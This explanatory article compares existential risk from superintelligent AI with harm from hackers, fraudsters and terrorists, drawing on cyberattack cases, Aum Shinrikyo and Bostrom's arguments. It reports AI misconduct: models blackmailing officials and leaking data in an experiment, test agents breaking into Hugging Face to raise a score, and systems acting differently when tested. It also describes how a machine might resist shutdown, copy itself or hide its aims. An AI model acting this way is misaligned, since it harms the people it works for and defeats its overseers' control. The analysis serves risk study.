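# Existential risk from superintelligent machines compared with the danger from hackers and criminals

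## What is being compared, and how did the question arise?

People often use one name for two different fears about artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that a machine far more capable than any human will escape human control and destroy civilisation or permanently cripple it. The second is that a hacker, fraudster or terrorist will do harm with a machine that follows their instructions. Researchers, politicians and security chiefs disagree about which deserves more worry, partly because they use the same words for different things.

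### The terms

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought. As far as anyone knows, none exists. A single system that could plan better than the best generals, argue better than the best lawyers and do better research than the best biologists would qualify. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess.

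An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Examples include an engineered virus that killed everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A catastrophe is a very large harm from which humanity could recover. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, but it counts as a catastrophe rather than an existential disaster because the population grew back.

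Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and calls her father for money. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. The UK's House of Lords Library gives the example of an experiment set in a fictional company, in which AI models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmailing officials and leaking sensitive information.

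Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. An example would be an AI agent (an AI system that receives a goal and tools and then chooses its own steps) that has copied itself onto rented computers in a dozen countries and keeps running after its owner tries to switch it off. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but a misaligned system may be easy to unplug, and people may also lose control of a system that isn't misaligned. The House of Lords Library calls the second case "passive" loss of control, in which people stop supervising a system because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, or because competitors who supervise less are getting ahead.

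Definitions of loss of control vary widely, so a headline about an AI "out of control" means little unless readers know how much control was lost and for how long. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On the loosest reading, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) mentions, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails has technically escaped control. Even the strictest definition does not imply extinction, because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident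 Management* (2026) notes, the outcomes would vary in severity even if people could never regain control, and in one of them humanity survives on the margins indefinitely.

### Three cases

Take a hospital whose computers have stopped working, and three ways it could have happened.

A gang with ordinary hacking tools breaks into a hospital's network, scrambles the patient records and demands money to restore them. Police have dealt with this kind of crime for decades.

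The same gang could also use an AI agent to find the weak point, write the malicious code and draft the ransom note. This makes the attack quicker and cheaper, and a less skilled gang could manage it, but the gang still chooses the aim.

The break-in could also happen without a gang. Suppose a company has told an AI agent to get the highest score it can on a test of medical prediction. The agent works out that the answers are on the hospital's servers, breaks in to get them, and takes down the records system in the process, though nobody asked for or wanted a break-in. Something similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Those agents were not superintelligent, and OpenAI regained control of them.

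The patients suffer equally in all three cases, but the aim comes from a different source in each, and that determines which remedies could work. Fear of prison may deter a gang, whether or not it uses AI. It is much less clear what would deter the agent, or whether deterrence is even the right concept.

Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction. They class scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons as "malicious use", and loss of control as a "malfunction", along with chatbots making up facts. They report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using AI in their operations, but that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control in their strict sense. Their evidence stops at December 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in.

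Some cases could begin as misuse and end as loss of control. For example, the House of Lords Library lists the possibility that someone might deliberately build an AI system that is hard to switch off, either to hurt others or to protect the system from interference.

### Three meanings of "more dangerous"

People can agree on every fact about criminals and superintelligence and still rank the two dangers differently, because they measure danger in different ways. One person may call criminals more dangerous because they do more harm per year now, while another may call a superintelligence more dangerous because the largest harm it could do is greater. A third may compare expected harm, which is the size of each harm multiplied by its probability.

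As an invented example, suppose that malicious people, with whatever tools they have, kill 2,000 people in an ordinary year, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million more. Their expected toll is 2,000 plus a thousandth of a million, or 3,000 deaths a year. Now suppose that a superintelligent machine has killed nobody but could kill all 8 billion people alive. Its expected toll depends on how likely that is.

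| Measure (all figures invented) | Malicious people | Superintelligent machine | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year now | 2,000 | 0 | People |
| Largest possible death toll | about 1 million | 8 billion | Machine |
| Expected deaths per year, if the machine's chance is 1 in 10 million a year | 3,000 | 800 | People |
| Expected deaths per year, if the machine's chance is 1 in 1 million a year | 3,000 | 8,000 | Machine |

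The first two rows give opposite answers, and neither needs an estimate of how likely the machine disaster is. Ranked by expected toll, the machine disaster becomes the greater danger once its yearly chance exceeds about 1 in 2.7 million. Crime has a record to count from, but nobody can measure a probability that small for an event that has never happened, so a good part of the argument is about whose guess to trust.

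The example also measures harm only in deaths, which suits hacking poorly because hacking mostly causes financial loss and disruption. Its count of 8 billion leaves out the generations who would never be born, and people who speak of existential risk usually care about them just as much. Including them enormously increases the expected loss from machines. Sceptics find this suspicious because, when the possible loss is large enough, almost any guessed probability makes machines the greater danger, even if there is little evidence for the guess.

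### From Good to MI5

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might one day take control, but the modern form of the argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who was also a wartime codebreaker. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), notes that Good also thought the "survival of man" depended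 on building such a machine.

The comparison with crime came later, at first mostly on internet forums. In one such discussion, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), the computer scientist Nick Szabo and the programmer Wei Dai disagreed over whether the law and computer security that restrain people would be enough to restrain superintelligent machines. The best-known statement of the fear of takeover is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre people whenever its goals conflicted with theirs, and that it might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. He also thought that it might protect humanity against other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology, which could make it a defence against the hackers and criminals whom the other side fears most.

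In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not mention crime. That November, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park issued a declaration that attributed substantial risks to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", without saying which was worse.

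Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, then took up the question in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*. In this speech, his yearly account of the threats facing Britain, given on 16 October 2025, he began with terrorism. He said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, and that his teams were running close to a record number of investigations. He then turned to hostile states, which he called a second menace "of equal or even greater scale". Over the previous year, the number of people under investigation for state threat activity had risen by 35%, and MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran.

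Near the end, McCallum called AI "one last risk I can't ignore" and described two kinds of danger. The first was misuse. He said terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks. The second was a future risk from AI systems that act on their own and "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was generally an optimist about technology and was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. "Artificial intelligence may never 'mean' us harm," he added, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

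McCallum was careful in this passage, and people have since read more into it than he claimed. He had counts of plots and suspects for terrorists and states, but he had no cases of autonomous AI to report and offered no estimate. He did not mention superintelligence or extinction. He also did not rank the new risk above the old ones, and he named only terrorists and state actors when he summed up the year's threats. He asked MI5 and its partners to think now about a danger that might come later. He hardly mentioned crime for profit, which makes up most hacking, anywhere in the speech.

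In January 2026 the House of Lords debated MI5's warning, and the discussion went beyond the warning itself. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened by calling the arrival of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". He asked the government to recognise it as an extinction threat and to prevent its development on British soil. He had prepared the speech with help from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban. Baroness Foster distinguished intentional harm, which she hoped would be fairly straightforward to identify and regulate, from unintentional or reckless harm, which she thought harder to detect. Baroness Kidron said AI would evade control because people had designed systems in which no one was responsible and no one could intervene in time. Baroness Bennett doubted much of the talk about human-level AI and preferred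 to discuss a power cut that had just left 45,000 households in Berlin without electricity. For the government, Lord Leong said the MI5 warning was about responsibility, not panic or science fiction.

### The two positions

People who fear superintelligent machines more than criminals point out that every criminal and terrorist so far has been a human opposed by other humans. Such a person has a body that police can find, needs money and usually accomplices, and in most cases wants to stay alive afterwards. Humanity has survived all of them. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would have none of these weaknesses and would out-think whoever tried to stop it, so humanity might not survive the first serious failure. Existing law would offer little protection, because it relies on offenders being afraid of prison.

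People who fear hackers and criminals more than superintelligent machines argue that superintelligence doesn't exist and perhaps never will, while every country has people who want to rob, sabotage or kill, and some of them already use AI. Explaining their motives doesn't require a theory of how machines might come to have aims. They also don't need a machine that beats humanity at everything, only one good enough for a single attack, which is likely to arrive sooner. On this view, working on an imagined machine takes effort away from defences that would protect people now.

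The first group accepts that such people are dangerous but considers them a lesser category of danger, because even the worst attack by a criminal would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild and look for whoever did it.

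## How much harm have hackers and criminals done, and what limits them?

The view that criminals are a lesser danger is based partly on the harm they have done so far. Hackers and online fraudsters take many billions of dollars a year but kill very few people. The deadliest terrorist attack in history, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000. Some of the costliest cyberattacks were not carried out by ordinary criminals.

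### Three large cyberattacks

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers. It was ransomware, which scrambles a computer's files and demands money to restore them, and it could spread between machines without anyone opening a file. Prosecutors allege that a hacking team working for the North Korean government was responsible, but this has not been proven in court. An American official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* said that WannaCry hit more than 150 countries and that the group's attacks, including this one, caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, if not billions.

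WannaCry locked 34 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) out of their systems, though nobody had aimed it at the NHS. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) compared that week's hospital records with the rest of the spring. The infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients a day and cancelled some 13,500 outpatient appointments. The lost work was worth £5.9 million. The health department, which also counted computer repairs, estimated the cost at about £92 million. Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in deaths, but they counted only deaths in emergency departments and called mortality a crude measure of harm. They could not tell how the delays affected patients, at least 139 of whom had urgent appointments for suspected cancer cancelled.

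NotPetya followed in June 2017 and did much more damage. It looked like ransomware, but its makers kept no record of the codes needed to unscramble the files, so victims could not have recovered their data by paying. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) attributes it to Russian military intelligence, which wanted to paralyse Ukraine's banks, firms and government. The attackers hid it in accounting software that Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. It spread abroad through the Ukrainian branches of multinational companies and stopped work at the drug maker Merck (which lost about $670 million), a FedEx subsidiary ($400 million) and the shipping company Maersk ($300 million).

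The eight large companies that Crosignani and colleagues traced lost about $1.8 billion in total. Their customers, who could not get deliveries, lost another $7.3 billion on a conservative estimate. The combined loss of about $9 billion is close to the $10 billion that CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, gives as the upper estimate for the whole world. The world economy produced roughly $80 trillion that year, so the most damaging cyberattack up to that time cost about 0.01% of world output.

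Besides costing money, hacking has disrupted hospital work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), staff at a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals lost access to their computers for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week. None of the six officers had stood trial when the department announced the charges.

Britain's costliest cyberattack came in August 2025, when hackers broke into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) and the company shut down its systems to stop them from taking over its whole network. Production stopped for five weeks. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grades such events, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). Wells (2025) reported that the disruption affected more than 5,000 organisations. Most of the loss fell outside JLR, as it had with NotPetya.

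It is still unclear who attacked Jaguar Land Rover. A loose collective of hackers claimed responsibility, and as late as May 2026 Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover profit slumps after cyber attack* (2026) linked the attack to the criminal group ShinyHunters and its associates. *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cited five unnamed people familiar with the investigation and reported that the collective's claim was false and that a Russian group was responsible. Investigators had not determined whether the Russian government ordered the attack, tolerated it or had nothing to do with it.

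American prosecutors blame governments for two of these attacks, and the third may have been the work of either criminals or a government. Governments can pay for skilled staff and protect them from arrest, so in a comparison with machines, the largest figures for harm by "hackers" partly reflect what states can do.

### What criminals take

Ordinary criminals do most of their damage through fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts the complaints that victims send to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025 the center received 1,008,597 complaints, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024 and about five times the 2020 figure. Fraud accounted for about 85% of the losses, and victims lost $8.6 billion to fake investments alone. Organised gangs in Southeast Asia run many of the cryptocurrency scams, using trafficked people as forced labour.

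Ransomware, which gets far more attention, accounts for only $32 million in the report. The FBI explains that this figure is much too low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and because some victims give no amount. Merck alone lost about twenty times as much to NotPetya. The total is also incomplete because it includes only what victims report, and an unknown number never report anything (CyberScoop, 2026). Some of the rise since 2020 may come from more victims filing complaints.

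Even if the true loss were several times higher, it would be a different kind of harm from the one people fear from superintelligence. Fraud ruins individual lives and moves money from victims to thieves, but it doesn't destroy the economy, which thieves need in order to spend what they steal.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a better test of how much harm a private group can do, because it had money, scientists and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who looked forward to the apocalypse. He taught that a final war was coming and that his followers would survive it. US Senate staff investigated the cult in 1995 and estimated that it had about $1 billion in assets and tens of thousands of followers, most of them in Russia. More than a thousand members in Japan, including trained chemists, doctors and engineers, had given up their jobs and homes to live in its compounds.

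Aum tried biological weapons first. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the bacteria were a strain that vets use as a vaccine, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult then turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and built a plant to make about 70 tonnes of it, but the plant never worked properly. In June 1994 members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the cult, and killed eight people.

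On New Year's Day 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near an Aum compound, and the cult destroyed most of its stock. When Asahara learned in March that police were about to raid him, he ordered an attack on the Tokyo subway to distract them. His chemists made a new batch in a hurry, and it was only about 30% pure. On 20 March five men carried it onto trains in plastic bags and pierced the bags with sharpened umbrella tips. Thirteen people died, a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020, and thousands went to hospital.

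Aum killed few people for a group with its resources. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed more than 200 times as many people as the subway attack, in an operation that cost $400,000 to $500,000, as estimated by the official US inquiry. The hijackers used airliners that other people had built and maintained, while Aum tried to build its weapon from scratch.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They found that Asahara's control over the cult helped him start the weapons programmes but also spoiled them, because he put trusted followers in charge and nobody could easily tell him when something wasn't working. The cult also needed an effective way to spread the sarin. A leaking bag releases vapour slowly, while an efficient sprayer would have spread it through the carriages.

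Danzig and colleagues did not find this entirely reassuring. They compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which several harmless turns don't make the next one safe. Aum also had years to improve. Its members had murdered a lawyer and his family in 1989, yet police did not raid its compounds until two days after the subway attack. With purer sarin and a better sprayer, the group could have killed far more people, though nowhere near all of humanity.

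### Why the harm has stayed limited

Hardly anyone wants everyone dead. Fraudsters need victims who have money, and ransomware gangs need companies that can still pay. Governments that attack their rivals want to gain something from it. Most terrorists have wanted attention or concessions, and the terrorism scholar Brian Jenkins argued in the 1970s that they gained more from a large audience than from a large death toll. Al-Qaeda later wanted both, but it still hoped to rule somewhere afterwards.

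Large plots also need accomplices, who can talk or get caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that each member of a plot has a 2% chance each year of confessing, boasting or making a mistake that leads police to the group. A lone plotter has a 98% chance of staying hidden for the year, but a group of 50 has only about 36%. In September 2026 Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man on suspicion of helping ShinyHunters, and according to International Business Times UK's *Convicted Hacker Umbreon Arrested on Suspicion of Aiding ShinyHunters* (2026), people close to the case said he had a previous conviction for hacking. The group was claiming at the time to have hacked the American federal police, so an arrest does not necessarily stop the others. A group that frightens its members can also keep secrets for years, as Aum did.

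Criminals are limited by a lack of skill and materials, especially for weapons that kill large numbers of people. Aum had enough money for its sarin programme but not enough engineering skill, and it never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax. Scarcity does less to stop specialists. American investigators concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before any trial. Scarcity also does less to stop hackers, because software costs nothing to copy. WannaCry used EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked in April 2017, and NotPetya spread partly with the same tool. The leak let attackers use EternalBlue without the skill needed to develop it.

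Attackers usually live in the society they attack, or at least depend on it, so their attacks can hurt them too. Russian officers aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, but it also reached companies in Russia, including the state oil company Rosneft. Someone who released a contagious disease would have even less control over where it went. Fear of prison also restrains many people, though less when a government protects them, and a suicidal attacker may not care.

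Finally, the victims repair the damage. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days while its staff handled most of its business by hand. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers of the affected companies used savings and bank credit to maintain investment and employment, and that many found new suppliers. JLR was back to normal production by mid-November 2025, with help from a £1.5 billion government loan guarantee. In each case most of the economy was still working, so the victims could get money, parts and labour from elsewhere.

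Victims are worse at learning. Before the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, Microsoft had released a patch for the weakness that EternalBlue exploited, but none of the NHS organisations that WannaCry hit had installed it. NotPetya exploited the same weakness about six weeks later, when WannaCry's damage was already widely known, though it could also steal passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. Luck also limited the harm. A researcher stopped WannaCry on its first evening by activating a "kill switch" in its code, and Ghafur and colleagues estimated that the lost hospital work would have cost £35 million instead of £5.9 million if WannaCry had infected every NHS trust.

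None of these limits is certain to hold. A person who wants everyone dead doesn't need a functioning society afterwards, and a sufficiently simple weapon would remove the need for accomplices and rare skills. There is a small literature on what would happen if such a person got such a weapon.

### People who would destroy the world

The philosopher Émile Torres complained in *Agential Risks* (2016) that writers on existential risk had studied dangerous technologies closely but largely ignored the people who might use them. Torres calls the danger from these users "agential risk" and separates "terror", meaning deliberate destruction, from "error", such as a laboratory accident. Considering users is a useful correction to lists that name only technologies, such as engineered viruses or nuclear weapons, because the danger also depends on how many people can get hold of them and what those people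 want.

In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018) Torres looked for "omnicidal" people, who would end humanity if they could do it by pressing a button. Most murderers and terrorists would not. Ted Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with homemade bombs, wanted to end industrial society but not the human race. Torres's candidates include believers who think that the world must perish before God can renew it, radical environmentalists who consider humanity a disease of the planet, and people who think that only extinction can end suffering. Others have private grudges against mankind. Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that he wanted to wipe out the human race.

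Some people clearly want humanity to die out, but it is much harder to say how many would act on that wish. Writing about extinction is easy, and an angry teenager who does so might hesitate if he could actually cause it. Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine shooters, was willing to kill, but the large bombs the pair left in the school cafeteria failed to explode. Hatred of humanity may also make it harder to finish a long scientific training or keep a team together. The argument depends heavily on how rarely the wish and the ability to cause extinction occur together, which nobody has measured.

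### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, who also wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), considered what would happen if the ability to do great harm became easy to acquire. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits more to luck than to care.

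Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. They need enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial plant can make. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have banned all three. Before scientists worked out the physics, they could not have known that a bomb would be hard to make.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts more than ten years. Today 15% would be 1.2 billion people, more than any disaster in recorded history has killed. Such a loss would be a catastrophe, but not by itself an existential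 disaster.

Bostrom attributes the vulnerability to three features of the present world. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and there is no world government to make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. If all 8 billion people could build the easy bomb in his example and one in a million did, there would be 8,000 explosions. At an average of 150,000 deaths each, slightly above the higher estimates for Hiroshima, they would kill 1.2 billion people.

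With a weapon that spreads by itself, such as a virus, one attacker might be enough. The question is then how likely it is that at least one person acts. Let *N* be the number of people able to act and *q* the chance that any one of them would do so in a given year. The chance that a particular person does nothing is 1 − *q*. If the people decide independently, the chance that all of them do nothing is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one acts is

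1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

As an invented example, suppose that *q*, the chance that a person able to make the weapon uses it in a given year, is one in a million. If 1,000 specialists can make it, the chance that at least one uses it that year is about 0.1%. If a million people can make it, the chance is about 63%. The risk rises because more people have the means, even though each person is no more likely to use the weapon. This is why Bostrom worries more about how easy destruction is than about human nature.

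The result is very sensitive to *q*. If *q* is one in 10 million, the yearly chance with a million people falls from 63% to about 10%. The formula also assumes that everyone who tries succeeds. If only one attempt in a hundred works, which seems generous given Aum's record, the original 63% falls to about 1%. Ordinary incompetence therefore provides a lot of protection, but a 1% yearly chance of a disaster this size would still be alarming, and the risk would add up over the years.

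The formula leaves out much more by assuming that people decide independently. Real people join movements, copy one another and respond to the same wars and prophecies. Suppose the million people belong to 1,000 sects of 1,000 members, and each sect acts as one. Each person's chance of acting is still one in a million, but there are only 1,000 separate decisions, so the chance that anyone acts drops to 0.1%. But when a sect does act, 1,000 people attack at once, which could overwhelm defences that would have stopped a single attacker.

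The people who gain access later may also differ from those who had it first. The first thousand would probably be scientists with long training, colleagues and careers to lose. If a million people could make the weapon, they would include people with fewer such ties, so *q* might rise along with *N*. The formula also leaves out the effect of one attempt on the next. A failed attack can alert the police and lead them to restrict materials, or it can teach the next attacker what to avoid.

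Bostrom thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence that the urn contains no black ball, though he does not claim to have proved that it contains one. Critics can fairly reply that defences improve too, since the science that makes a virus easier to design may also make a vaccine quicker to produce. The hypothesis holds only if attack becomes easier faster than defence does, at least once and for long enough to matter. The record of cybercrime and terrorism does not settle whether that will happen, because the attackers in every past case still faced most of the old limits.

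To stop every member of the apocalyptic residual, a state would have to know what everyone was doing. As a possible remedy, Bostrom describes a system in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones that a monitoring centre can check. He acknowledges that a government with such powers could use them to make itself impossible to remove, which would be an existential disaster even if nobody ever built the weapon.

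## Why might a superintelligent machine be more dangerous than any criminal?

People who consider superintelligence the greater danger argue that a machine might not face the limits that hold criminals back, and that it could work against humanity even if nobody intended it to.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives one leading version of the argument and estimates how probable it is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as a series of claims about the period up to 2070. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act skillfully, and people will have strong incentives to do so. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look good enough to use. Some of the faulty systems will seek power over people and eventually take all of it, which will be an existential catastrophe.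 Much of the dispute is about why a machine would seek power.

### Why a machine might seek power

Nick Bostrom gave the standard answer in 2012. Certain intermediate aims make an agent more likely to succeed whatever its final goal is, so intelligent agents with quite different goals are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's five examples: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

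Suppose a university asks a machine to prove as many theorems as it can. The machine can't prove any while it is off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*). The machine would prove fewer theorems if someone gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent that too. Extra computers would help, as would the money to buy them, so it has a reason to seek both. It has all these reasons even though nobody told it to value survival or wealth.

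They also describe a mathematical version by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It represents a goal as a reward function, which gives every situation a score, and defines the "power" of a situation as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, the best strategy for a randomly chosen reward function tends to lead to situations with more power. In a simple hypothetical case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leaves one possible outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the ten outcomes are scored at random, shutdown scores highest only one time in ten, so staying on is the best strategy the other nine times.

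Companies train real systems towards particular goals, not random ones, and these systems don't follow perfect strategies. *The Veto Variable* accepts a related criticism from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that random desires produce only a bias towards such choices. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a machine to have an incentive to seek power, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive will be or whether the machine will act on it.

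An agent with such an incentive wouldn't have to hate anyone. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, compares humanity to an ant colony on a building site. The builders have nothing against ants, but they destroy the colony because it is in the way and they are stronger. Torres adds that a machine doesn't need feelings to be dangerous, any more than a heat-seeking missile needs them to hit its target. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that it doesn't need consciousness either. Companies train AI systems to carry out increasingly complex strategies, and a strategy can do harm whether or not the system experiences anything.

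Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, replies that machines will have no intrinsic drive to survive. Animals have one because evolution favoured those that did, and nobody needs to build one into a computer. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Torres quotes, makes the more general point that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Both are right about intelligence, but the argument does not assume an intrinsic drive. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct. LeCun's claim does weaken the argument in another way, because a machine that valued survival only as a means would give it up whenever its other goals counted for more. In people, fear of death can override almost everything else they care about. If designers gave such a machine a strong enough goal of obeying people, it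 would accept shutdown.

Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but he objects that the argument for existential risk needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that the step from self-preservation to catastrophic resistance needs substantial extra assumptions.

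The disagreement, then, is about what other goals a machine would have, and training can instill the wrong ones in two ways. Designers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head. An agent may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent had learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

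Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems improve. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, cites an experiment in which designers had specified the goal badly, and more capable agents strayed further from what was intended, sometimes suddenly. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave when breaking a rule would earn it a higher score. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to get reward.

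Hadshar found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes, and called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to such an example than anything available in 2023. But the agents broke into the company to do well on a test, which is very different from trying to rule people. Thorstad's stronger claim remains unproven.

### When a failure allows no second try

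People could manage a machine with the wrong goals if they could always switch it off, fix it and try again. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argues that the main difference between hacking and a failure of superintelligence is that people would not get a second chance. When computer security fails, someone loses money, privacy or perhaps their life, but the defenders can try again. The paper puts the failures of ordinary AI in the same class. If the controls on a superintelligence failed, however, everyone might die, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake.

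Defences against a superintelligent machine need a stricter standard than defences against criminals. Consider a hypothetical defence that stops, on average, 999 of every 1,000 attacks. Over 1,000 attacks, a company can expect about one break-in, which it can pay for and repair. If a single break-in would end civilisation, the same defence has a 63% chance of allowing one over 1,000 attacks. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker conclude that AI safety must allow no successful attacks, but they think this is impossible because every security system eventually fails.

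Treating control as all or nothing overstates the contrast between superintelligent machines and criminals. OpenAI lost control of the agents that broke into Hugging Face and then regained it, so people can survive and learn from at least some failures of AI control. Loss of control would be final only with a machine strong enough to prevent a second try. There are reasons to doubt that lessons from weaker machines would apply to that one, which would give no useful warning if it behaved well until nobody could stop it. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising visible attempts to gain power could teach a system to make them discreetly.

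Unplugging the machine at that point might not work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or steal secrets to bargain with. It could also send its own code to a foreign government with a promise of world domination. They compare people trying to control it to small children trying to control an adult. The comparison assumes a very large gap in ability. A machine only slightly cleverer than its opponents might make a mistake and get caught, as clever criminals do.

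### A master criminal and a superintelligence

The table compares an exceptionally able criminal with a superintelligence and the AI systems of late 2026. The entries for a superintelligence are hypothetical, and a real one might not have every trait.

| Trait | Master criminal | Superintelligence | AI systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Expert in one or two fields | Better than the best humans in almost every field | Very strong at hacking, uneven at research |
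| Speed | Thinks at human speed and has to sleep | Could think far faster, but would still wait for physical events | Fast with text and code, but must wait for experiments |
| Number of copies | One | As many as the available computers can run | Many at once, on computers that people control |
| Need for accomplices | Usually needs some | Could use copies, but might need people or robots for physical work | Can hack without step-by-step direction, but rely on people for computers and electricity |
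| Lifespan | Decades | No natural limit | No natural limit, though their owners can delete them |
| Stake in human society | Needs food, money and usually other people | Perhaps none, once it could maintain its own machines | Depend on people for chips, power and repairs |
| Fear of punishment | Common, but weaker with state protection or a wish to die | None, unless its designers built in something similar | Training can discourage behaviour, but this may not resemble fear |

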